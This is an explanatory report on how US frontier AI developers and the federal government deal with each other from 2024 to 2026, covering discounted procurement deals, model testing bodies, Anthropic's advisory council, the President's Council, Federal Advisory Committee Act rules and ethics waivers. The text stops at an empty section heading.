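# Frontier AI developers and governments: advisory bodies, discounted access and the national interest

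## How AI developers and governments deal with each other

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, analyse documents and find security flaws. The main American developers are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Governments buy these models, test them for dangerous abilities, sometimes write rules for them, and take advice from the people who build them. The companies recruit former officials as advisers, offer their products to public agencies for a dollar or less, and compete for military contracts.

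In the United States, most of these ties date from 2025 and 2026, and both sides tend to describe them in patriotic terms. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced that OpenAI would supply ChatGPT to agencies for $1 per agency. The GSA's acting head, Michael Rigas, said in the announcement that the government's use of AI was critical to showing that the country leads the world in the field. Anthropic made a similar offer a week later, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, tied it to "America's AI leadership", MeriTalk reported. It is harder to judge whether a contract or discount is evidence that a company's aims match the national interest, and the answer depends largely on what each side gets from it.

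### The state bodies

Civilian agencies mostly buy AI through contracts that GSA has negotiated. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) also signs its own contracts. Its AI office, which is responsible for getting AI tools to the armed forces quickly, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 (Newsroom America, 2026, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*). The new name follows a September 2026 executive order in which President Trump told every agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Some agencies still had not done so by December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The change is only in wording, and some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super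 intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

The Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) does part of the testing, evaluating advanced models for safety and capability. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, receives. In November 2026 CAISSI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Since June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence agency, has been responsible for judging which models have advanced hacking abilities.

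Several White House offices try to coordinate on AI. In the spring of 2026, the Commerce Secretary invited White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to help manage CAISSI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. In October, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar" as well.

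### What each side wants

The companies want revenue, but the early federal deals brought them users and almost no revenue. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported in *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로* that OpenAI put the number of American public servants on ChatGPT above one million in September 2026 and thought its next agreement could extend access to 23 million. Under that agreement, described in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, agencies pay no licence fee and half the normal charge for usage, so revenue rises as staff use the model more.

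Developers also want influence over policy. In May 2026, a draft executive order would have given the government access to certain new models for up to 90 days before their developers released them to other partners. Some industry officials pushed for 14 days. The order that Trump signed in June allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). That limit is closer to the industry's request than to the draft. Lobbying may explain this, but officials may have had their own reasons for shortening the period.

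Companies also gain legitimacy, though this is harder to measure. Having federal agencies among its users can help a company reassure a nervous bank or hospital, and a government security approval offers some of the same reassurance. Companies can also obtain threat information that only the state holds. The June order provides for classified tests of models' hacking abilities and lets agencies share the results with developers "as appropriate". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that participants will gain closer security collaboration and face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models.

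The government's first aim is to get capable models. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the national security agencies to work with industry so that the most advanced models are broadly available to their staff. The second aim, at least in public statements, is to save money. In August 2026, *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (Robles, 2026) reported savings of over $1.6 billion from OneGov, GSA's programme of government-wide deals with technology companies, which covers far more than AI. Any such total depends on what agencies would otherwise have bought, and at what price.

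Officials also want leverage over developers. The Congressional Research Service records that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, even though the administration's general policy on testing is voluntary. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Such a request has more force when the company also hopes for federal business. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes companies working with the White House on undisclosed safety measures in the same weeks that they pitched ideas for keeping their federal contracts.

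### The roles a government can hold

As a customer, a government can set conditions on the models it buys, or buy from another developer. Governments sometimes use this purchasing power in place of law. For example, the July 2025 order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" specifies which models agencies may buy. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) identifies it as one of the forerunners of the June 2026 order.

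A **regulator** makes rules that bind a company whether or not it sells to the state. The federal government has largely kept out of this role for frontier models. The June order, Executive Order 14409, rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance under its testing provisions (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). New York and California have passed their own laws on frontier models. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that the Justice Department has intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, so a company can be subject to a state's rules while the federal government is in court over whether they should stand.

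As a **tester**, a government measures what a model can do, whether or not it has the power to act on the result. In 2024 the Commerce Department's standards institute, CAISSI's parent body, reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The 2026 order added the classified tests. Developers may volunteer a model, and the director of the NSA decides whether it is a "covered frontier model", which the order does not define. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outsider in a position to catch an error. The public cannot check the procedure either. Officials finished the voluntary framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), but had still not released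 it by the time of the network's September report, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A government is an **advised party** when people from AI developers, or experts close to them, tell it what they think it should do. They give this advice both in formal committees with legal duties and in private meetings. Companies also have their own advisory councils, which are not public bodies.

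A government can also promote exports. In his July 2025 order "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", Trump told the Commerce Department to set up a programme to help American companies sell packages of chips, models and applications abroad.

One government often holds several of these roles at once, and a single department may too. Commerce houses the testing centre, CAISI, and runs the export programme. The Pentagon buys models for the armed forces, and the NSA, a part of the Pentagon, decides which models count as covered. Combining roles gives officials reasons to want different things from the same test. Critics quoted by ABC News worried that CAISI might soften its findings in deference to industry as its staff began reporting informally to the White House. Others thought the move could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

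In the autumn of 2026, different parts of the US government treated Anthropic very differently. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court after the department had excluded it as a supplier. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that GSA nevertheless signed an expanded agreement on 27 October, giving agencies 40% off the company's usage charges. The health department had also given Anthropic a contract without competition. A claim that "the government" trusts or distrusts a company is therefore unclear unless it specifies which part of the government is meant, and in which role.

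### How an American agency buys software

Most of the AI deals with civilian agencies run through the Multiple Award Schedule, a system of long-term contracts that GSA signs with commercial suppliers. GSA settles the terms and ceiling prices in advance, and an agency that wants the product places an order against the contract. Under GSA's *MAS Ordering Quick Reference Guide*, the agency, not GSA, awards and manages that order. A place on the Schedule makes it easy for agencies to buy from a company but does not commit them to buy. When GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT on 5 August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Get Approval for Civilian Contracts* (2025) noted that agencies would ordinarily spend months negotiating their own terms. The one-dollar offers also came through the Schedule.

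AI suppliers also face a security review. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers and are used over the internet, so that each agency need not repeat the whole assessment. It has three main authorisation levels, Low, Moderate and High, based on how much damage a breach would do. Providers used to need a federal agency to sponsor their application, but a newer route, FedRAMP 20x, removes that requirement (GSA, *AI in action*, 2025).

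In August 2025 FedRAMP also began prioritising conversational AI services. To qualify, a service needed demonstrated demand within government, a place on the Schedule and the ability to meet the 20x requirements within two months (GSA, 2025). ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the priority list, with Low authorisation planned by early November. The one-dollar offer therefore came before that approval. At the end of the year GSA was still awaiting the programme's first three Low authorisations, which it expected in January 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced Moderate authorisation in April.

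Agencies can also try models before they commit. GSA runs a shared platform for this, USAi, which was free until GSA began charging for it in September 2026 (Will, 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies to seek "full and open competition", in which every qualified supplier may bid, unless an exception applies. Orders from the Schedule satisfy the Act because the Schedule is open to all qualified suppliers. For orders above $15,000, agencies must still compare quotes from at least three Schedule holders, according to the reference site PolicyRisk. A $1 order falls far below that threshold, so a token price also removes this requirement to consider rivals.

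A sole-source award goes to one supplier without competition. The Act permits it only in limited cases, such as when only one supplier can meet the need, when delay would seriously harm the government, or when disclosing what the agency wants to buy would harm national security. The contracting officer normally has to justify the choice in writing, get the justification approved (by more senior officials for larger contracts), and publish it.

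### Timeline, 2024 to 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Commerce's standards institute signs testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump rescinds President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety | Congressional Research Service |
| 20 March 2025 | Trump orders agencies to consolidate purchasing, the basis for OneGov | GSA |
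| June and July 2025 | The Pentagon awards OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each | Pentagon announcements |
| 5 August 2025 | GSA adds ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to the Schedule | Bloomberg Government |
| 6 August 2025 | OpenAI offers ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 | GSA |
| 12 August 2025 | Anthropic offers Claude to all three branches of government for $1 | MeriTalk |
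| 25 August 2025 | FedRAMP gives priority to conversational AI | GSA |
| Early 2026 | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic, and a court fight follows | Wilkinson |
| 27 April 2026 | OpenAI announces FedRAMP Moderate authorisation | OpenAI |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on voluntary testing before release | Federal Register |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump signs a memorandum on AI for national security | Congressional Research Service |
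| August 2026 | Officials complete the voluntary testing framework | CBS News |
| September 2026 | Trump orders agencies to say "super intelligence" | Giella |
| September 2026 | Trump asks leading developers to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact | ABC News |
| 10 September 2026 | OpenAI and GSA announce an agreement with usage-based prices | OpenAI |
| October 2026 | Trump names Jay Clayton AI czar | Reuters |
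| 27 October 2026 | GSA announces a usage-based agreement with Anthropic | Wilkinson |
| 13 November 2026 | The Pentagon renames its AI office the Super Intelligence Office | Newsroom America |
| December 2026 | Some agencies still use the term "AI" despite the September order | Giella |

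## Advisory bodies of companies and of governments

Companies and governments both take advice from groups of outside experts, which they call councils, boards or committees. A company chooses the members of its own advisory council, and membership carries no public office or duties. A government advisory committee is a group that a government body sets up or uses to obtain advice. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 usually governs how these committees work.

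Company and government advisory bodies differ in who appoints their members, to whom the members owe duties, what the body must publish, and whether anyone must act on its advice. The table also covers company boards of directors because former officials join them too, though directors have very different powers from members of advisory bodies.

| | Company advisory council | Company board of directors | Government advisory committee |
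|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints members? | The company | Shareholders, or whoever the company's charter names | The President, an agency or Congress |
| To whom do members owe duties? | The company, under whatever contract they signed | The company, under corporate law | The government, if they serve as special government employees (part-time officials under most federal ethics law) |
| What must the body publish? | Nothing | Little, unless the company sells shares to the public | Its charter, notices of meetings, minutes and most of its papers |
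| Must anyone act on its advice? | No | Its votes bind the company | No, though the President must respond to some reports |

### Anthropic's council

Anthropic (2025) announced its National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council on 27 August 2025, about two weeks after offering Claude to the government for $1. The company named eleven members to the council.

| Member | Background |
|---|---|
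| Roy Blunt | Former senator for Missouri, member of the Select Committee on Intelligence |
| David Cohen | Former deputy director of the CIA, Treasury under secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence |
| Richard Fontaine | Former adviser to Senator John McCain, head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank |
| Christopher Fonzone | Former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, general counsel to the Director of National Intelligence |
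| Lisa Gordon-Hagerty | Former head of the National Nuclear Security Administration under Trump |
| Josh Hodges | Former national security adviser to House Speaker Mike Johnson |
| Jill Hruby | Former head of the National Nuclear Security Administration under Biden |
| Mike Kuiken | Former national security adviser to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer |
| Dave Luber | Former director of cybersecurity at the NSA |
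| Patrick Shanahan | Former acting Secretary of Defense under Trump |
| Jon Tester | Former senator for Montana, chairman of the subcommittee on defence appropriations |

The company called the group bipartisan, and its membership supports that description. It includes a Republican and a Democratic former senator, aides to the leaders of both parties in Congress, and two people who ran the same nuclear weapons agency under administrations of different parties. Their experience is mostly in intelligence, weapons, law and public budgets. Tester's former subcommittee oversaw $800 billion in defence and intelligence spending. At the time of the announcement, Hodges and Kuiken also sat on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a public body that advises Congress.

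The council's members would help Anthropic find and develop uses of AI that strengthen the United States and its close allies, in areas such as cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and scientific research. They would also help the company deepen its partnerships with public bodies, and would support industry standards for responsible national security uses. The partnerships are partly commercial, since several of the members' former employers were already customers or partners. Anthropic was developing nuclear safeguards with the National Nuclear Security Administration and already had its Pentagon contract.

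Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as a way for Anthropic to secure its place in a wealthy market and win political support for its access to scarce computing power. It inferred this from the council's membership and what the company was selling at the time. That interpretation fits Anthropic's stated aim of deeper partnerships, but so does the simpler explanation that a company new to defence work wanted people who understood it. New India Abroad's *Anthropic forms national security advisory council to guide AI use in government* noted that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a comparable body at that point.

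In its announcement, Anthropic did not give the members' pay or terms of office, or promise to publish their advice. Outsiders cannot tell how often the council meets or whether the company has ever declined a contract because of it. Anthropic said it would name more members in the following months, but there is little public sign that it did, or that anyone has left.

The Pentagon dispute tested what the council could do. Early in 2026 the department excluded Anthropic as a supplier, within months of the company recruiting a former acting Secretary of Defense. Whatever access the council's members provided did not prevent the exclusion. Their advice is not public, but they may have tried to mediate in private or encouraged the company to hold its position.

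Other former officials openly sided with Anthropic. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reported that in October 2026 former CIA director Leon Panetta, who was not a founding member of the council, and a group of former national security officials asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the company's case. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the country's lead in AI. The public learns more from such a filing than from a seat on the council, because the signatories commit to an argument that others can read and answer.

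### Advisers with a vote

One member of the council, Fontaine, has real power over Anthropic through his separate post as a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose the company's directors. According to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment, the existing trustees pick new ones in consultation with the company. Jacobin's *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) points out that four trustees elect most of the board and that one of them runs a leading national security think tank. It argues that the security establishment did not have to buy Anthropic to gain a say in its decisions.

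That argument is much stronger for the trust than for the council. The company can ignore Fontaine's advice as a council member, but as a trustee he helps choose members of the board that can dismiss its chief executive. Still, he is one of four trustees, and his career in foreign policy does not show how he votes.

Paul Nakasone's position at OpenAI is also stronger than a council member's. Nakasone, a retired general who led both the NSA and U.S. Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, joined OpenAI's board of directors in June 2024. He also joined its safety and security committee. Luber, who sits on Anthropic's council, was director of cybersecurity at the NSA and executive director of Cyber Command.

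A director votes on the company's major decisions and has legal duties to make informed decisions (care) and to put the company's interests before their own (loyalty). A director who breaches these duties can be sued. An advisory council member has no vote, and has no such duties unless a contract creates them.

Neither post creates a duty to the United States government. As a director, Nakasone has obligations to OpenAI and to the purposes in its founding documents, which include benefiting humanity. Former officials must still protect the secrets they learned in office, but that obligation comes from their old jobs. A former general on a board is therefore better placed than an outside adviser to change what a company does, but also has a stronger obligation to serve the company's interests.

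### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act partly because it worried about private influence. A House report on the bill warned that special interest groups might use seats on government committees to promote their own concerns. The Act lets outsiders advise the government but requires them to do so largely in public.

Before a committee meets, it must have a **charter**, a public document that sets out its purpose, the official it reports to, its expected cost and roughly how often it will meet. Most committees expire after two years unless the government renews them.

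The membership must be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. The Act sets no quotas and does not list which groups must be represented, so officials have wide discretion. But in 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that a presidential commission on policing had broken the Act, in part because all its members came from law enforcement.

Meetings are normally open to the public, who may also submit written statements. The government must announce them in the Federal Register, its official gazette. Officials can close a meeting, or part of one, for reasons such as protecting classified information or trade secrets. A federal employee, the designated federal officer, approves the agenda and attends. The committee must keep detailed minutes and make its reports and working papers available, subject to the exemptions in freedom of information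 law.

The notices are short. In 2024 the Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024) announced a five-hour online meeting, told the public where to find the livestream and named the responsible federal officer. The department's *Office of Science Advisory Committee* (2026) gave notice of another open meeting in March 2026 and cited the same legal requirement, so the procedure remains in use under Trump.

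The Act leaves several gaps. It does not cover groups made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, or committees that the CIA or the Director of National Intelligence sets up. Under GSA's rules, officials can also meet a group of outsiders to hear each person's views, as long as they do not ask for the group's collective advice. Subcommittees that report to a full committee can usually work in private if the full committee then properly discusses their findings.

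Company councils fall outside the Act because it covers only groups that the President or a federal agency has "established or utilized" to obtain advice. Anthropic, for example, set up its own council to advise the company. It is less clear whether the Act would apply if officials began to consult such a group regularly. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Justice Department did not "utilize" an American Bar Association committee, in the Act's sense, by routinely seeking its views on possible judges. The federal appeals court in Washington later read the word to mean that an agency must actually manage or control the group.

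Anthropic's council could therefore brief the Pentagon every month and remain exempt, as long as the Pentagon did not run it. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because a law that covered every private group whose opinion an official values would include trade unions, charities and professional bodies, and would discourage officials from asking anyone for advice. But the rule also lets a company organise advice to the state without making any of the disclosures the state would have to make if it organised the same advice itself.

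### The Homeland Security board

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board was the first federal board to bring together the heads of the main frontier AI developers. The Department of Homeland Security announced it in April 2024, under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. Its role was to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and transport. Its 22 members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Other members included civil rights leaders, academic researchers, a state governor, a city mayor and the heads of an airline and an oil company. The Homeland Security Secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, said he had deliberately left out social media companies, a choice that excluded Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk.

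Biden's order placed the board under a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt a committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The secretary must still publish the committee's purpose and membership. A government committee can therefore have only a few of the Act's duties, so its official status alone does not show how open it is.

The board's one substantial document was a voluntary framework for keeping AI in critical infrastructure safe, which the department developed with the members and published in November 2024. It recommended that cloud companies check on their customers and watch for suspicious activity, that developers test models for dangerous abilities, and that infrastructure operators keep people involved in important decisions. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump rescinded the order that had created the board. The same day,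 the department ended the membership of all its advisory committees, including the board, whose members had served for less than nine months.

### The President's Council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is a much older kind of body. Presidents have had panels of scientific advisers since Franklin Roosevelt created one in 1933. Trump re-established the council in January 2025, in an order that describes global technological dominance as a national security imperative. He continued it that September (Federal Register, 2025) but named no members until the following spring. In February 2026, Foushee (2026) and other members of Congress wrote to its co-chairs, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to ask for research funding to be restored and for more transparency about the council.

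The White House order *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* gives members travel expenses but no pay, and has the Energy Department provide money and staff support. It delegates the President's functions under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, "insofar as" the Act may apply, except the duty to report to Congress. When a presidential committee submits a public report, the Act gives the President or a delegate one year to tell Congress what the government proposes to do about it, or why it proposes to do nothing. Companies have no such duty to explain why they ignore advice from their own councils.

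On 25 March 2026 the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* named the first 13 members:

- Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz
- Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google
- Safra Catz, former chief executive of the software company Oracle
- Michael Dell, chief executive of Dell Technologies
- Jacob DeWitte, chief executive of the nuclear power company Oklo
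- Fred Ehrsam, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase
- Larry Ellison, executive chairman of Oracle
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia
- John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara
- Bob Mumgaard, chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems
- Lisa Su, chief executive of the chipmaker AMD
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta

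Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics, is the only university researcher among the council's 13 members. In Trump's first term, academics held about half the seats. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* lists seven academics out of 13 for that term, while Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, counted everyone who served and found eight university scientists out of 15. According to Scientific American, Biden's council had 19 academic researchers among its 28 members, excluding the chairs.

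The kind of business member has also changed. Taylor notes that earlier councils mostly drew on companies' technical leaders, such as heads of research, and that only two members of Trump's first-term council were chief executives. PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024) lists William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, among the attendees. In 2026 Nvidia's seat went to its chief executive, and Microsoft had no seat. Both chief scientists and chief executives work for their companies, but a chief executive is directly responsible for sales and the share price.

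Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, pointed out that the council does not include Altman, Musk or anyone from Microsoft. Anthropic has no seat either. Of the leading American frontier AI developers, only Google and Meta are connected to the council through a founder, while suppliers of chips, servers and cloud computing have several seats. Zuckerberg, who was not on the Homeland Security board, is on the council, while Altman, Amodei and Nadella, who were on that board, are not. Only Huang and Su have served on both. Companies' merits probably changed much less in the two years between these appointments than the preferences of the administrations making them, so a seat is poor evidence of how much a company has to offer the country.

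The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) objects that the council gives billionaires, large technology companies and cryptocurrency interests another route to power. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist quoted in Scientific American, complained that it had no biologist at a time of growing competition in biotechnology. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, was less surprised, telling the magazine that councils have generally reflected the president's priorities and that this one matches Trump's interest in AI, quantum computing and nuclear fusion.

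Evans's point would help the administration in a dispute over balance, since the Act ties balance to a committee's functions. A council on advanced computing can reasonably include people who build advanced computers. But the White House also said that the council would focus on what new technologies mean for American workers, and the first 13 members include no trade unionist or labour economist. The order allows up to 24 members, so Trump could still appoint some to the remaining 11 seats.

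Seven months after those appointments, the council had still not met. AIP's *THE WEEK OF NOV 2, 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, listed the council's first meeting among the coming week's events. The members were to advise the administration's new Super Intelligence Task Force, which consists of cabinet officials, other Trump appointees and White House staff. The administration then cancelled the meeting, which had been planned for 6 November. Sunil's *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* (2026) reported that the Energy Department briefly gave 13 November as the new date on its website, then withdrew it.

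The cancellation came three days after Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, as Rowe (2026) emphasised in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, and a day after technology shares fell sharply. The White House did not respond to questions about its reason, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网's *科技股大跌次日，美国白宫突然取消顶级科技顾问会议* (2026), so any link to the elections or the markets is a guess. The cancellation left the council without a public meeting at which to discuss or adopt recommendations.

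The current council could produce advice similar to that of the Biden council, which in August 2022, for example, sent the President recommendations on how to spend new money for semiconductor research. These are still listed in the White House's *Documents Reports*. According to Scientific American, subcommittees do most of the work, and staff at a federally funded research institute largely prepare the reports. Because the advice is published, anyone can compare it with what the government later did.

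Companies can reach the administration without the council. On 3 December 2026 members of the task force met SpaceX (the owner of xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which had signed the administration's AI accord. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, and to aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by 31 January 2027. These details come from a White House statement, which Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

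Three of those six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, have no one on the President's Council. The Act does not apply to the task force because it consists of officials. A meeting to agree on how companies will carry out their commitments is not normally an advisory committee either. Such talks can be more useful than a council's report because the people present can commit their companies, but the public learns only what the White House chooses to announce.

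### Detachment 201

An Army programme is harder to classify. On 13 June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new Reserve unit called Detachment 201, the Executive Innovation Corps. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta; Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI; and Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI who was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. The Army wanted them to serve about 120 hours a year and advise on matters such as recruiting technical specialists and adopting commercial technology faster.

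The executives' work resembles that of an advisory council, but legally they are soldiers. The government appointed them, and they swore an oath to support and defend the Constitution. On duty they must obey lawful orders and are subject to military law. Members of Anthropic's council take on none of these obligations by joining. The executives still had obligations to their employers after being commissioned, and the Army said it would keep them away from decisions involving those companies. How well that separation can work is a question for ethics law.

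Nobody has to follow the lieutenant colonels' advice. They are middle-ranking officers, several grades below the generals who run major Army programmes, and senior commanders can overrule them. Their influence is likely to depend less on rank than on their knowledge and on how much senior officers want to hear from them.

The detachment is closer to a company council than to the President's Council in what it makes public. The Army treats it as a military unit, with no public meetings and no requirement for balanced membership. The Army could argue that the Act does not apply because the members are federal officers, or because each gives individual advice. The first argument is open to challenge, because federal employment law says that reservists who are not on active duty do not count as employees merely because of their commission. Unlike a company council's papers, the memos and emails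 that the four members produce as officers are government records, so anyone can request them under the Freedom of Information Act, though the Army may withhold some.

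## Conflicts of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when they owe a duty to one party and have another interest, such as a shareholding or a second employer, that could affect how they carry out that duty. A conflict arises from the person's position and does not imply misconduct. The technology executives in Detachment 201 have had conflicts since the Army commissioned them, however carefully they behave. Organisations can also have conflicts, as when a company helps an agency write a specification and may be tempted to write it around its own product.

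American ethics law mostly bars people with conflicts from taking part in particular decisions and seldom bans the positions themselves. Proving a breach therefore usually requires facts that outsiders do not have, such as which meetings an official attended or what an ethics lawyer had approved. Public evidence more often shows an appearance of conflict, meaning that a reasonable observer could doubt someone's impartiality. The public record shows no prosecution or official finding of a breach in the prominent AI cases of 2025 and 2026.

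| Form of conflict | Main US rule | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser has a stake in the advice | 18 U.S.C. 208 bars government employees from matters that affect their finances | Waivers, broad policy work and advisers who are not government employees |
| An official may later join the company | Section 208 covers job negotiations, and 18 U.S.C. 207 limits contact with the government afterwards | Officials can usually take the job and help behind the scenes |
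| A company helps write rules it will be bought under | Purchasing rules on organisational conflicts | They do not cover lobbying or voluntary agreements |
| A government buys from a company and regulates it | No general rule | Officials may let one role influence the other |

### The criminal statute

Section 208 makes it a crime for executive branch employees to participate "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would affect their own finances. The ban also covers matters that would affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or any organisation the employee serves as a director or trustee. The maximum penalty is a year in prison, or five years for a wilful breach. Nominees for senior posts promise in writing to comply, as one White House technology nominee did in an ethics agreement released by the Office of Government Ethics (2025).

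A "particular matter" can be a contract, an investigation or a rule aimed at a definable group, such as chipmakers. A policy that affects a large and varied group does not count. An official with shares in an AI company could not negotiate the company's government contract but might lawfully help write a national strategy that raises the value of the whole industry.

Officials can avoid a breach by selling the asset or recusing themselves from the matter. Ethics regulations also exempt holdings of up to $15,000 in a publicly traded company. Levinthal (2026), in *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor*, reports that Army Under Secretary Michael Obadal bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of shares in SpaceX, xAI's owner, on the day it went public in June 2026. SpaceX does billions of dollars of business with the Pentagon but has no Army contracts. The purchase looks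 awkward, but the exemption probably makes it lawful.

An official can also get a waiver. The person responsible for the appointment may grant one in advance if the interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the official's work. Members of government advisory committees face an easier test, which requires that person to certify that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. A member can meet this test even with a very large interest.

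Section 208 applies to special government employees, whom the government expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. It does not apply to "representative" members of advisory committees, who speak for an outside group such as an industry or a trade union. The government wants to hear their group's view, so requiring them to be impartial would make little sense. But in 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies had appointed people as representatives when they wanted independent expertise, which exempted those people from the conflict rules.

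Reserve officers on active duty solely for training count as special government employees, so the Army's promise to keep the members of Detachment 201 away from decisions involving their companies partly restates existing law. Neither the promise nor the statute covers general advice well. For example, an executive who urges the Army to adopt commercial AI faster helps every supplier, including their own employer.

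### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency as an unpaid special government employee and stayed at his firm, Craft Ventures. A New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), reported that he received two waivers in March 2025. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and the rest were too small to influence his work. Michigan Public (2025) reported that he had given up stakes in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but that he and Craft still held more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI.

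Both descriptions could be accurate. A wealthy investor can hold hundreds of small stakes, and by 2025 many software companies had some tie to AI. But the public could not check the waivers' claims because Sacks's financial disclosure was not available, an objection raised in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

White House counsel David Warrington granted the crypto waiver a month after Trump had fired the director of the Office of Government Ethics. The Lever called it a "blanket" waiver. The passage it quoted covers matters "of general applicability" in the digital asset industry, meaning industry-wide rules rather than, for example, a case against one company. That still gives someone with investments in the industry a great deal of power. Kathleen Clark, an ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public that these were "sham ethics waivers"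 that lacked a rigorous and objective analysis.

A valid waiver removes criminal liability for the work it covers, so the strongest criticism is that the White House judged its own adviser's interests too generously. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) published a letter that September questioning Sacks's status as a special government employee. The 130-day limit on that status is not strict, because an agency only has to estimate honestly in advance how many days the person will work. Someone who then works longer keeps the status for the rest of that year.

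In March 2026 the White House confirmed Sacks as co-chair of the President's Council. In September CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI. He told the network that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic". Light regulation would probably benefit Craft's portfolio, but many people with no investments in AI share his view, so the fact that he holds it is weak evidence that his investments influenced him.

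### Members of the President's Council

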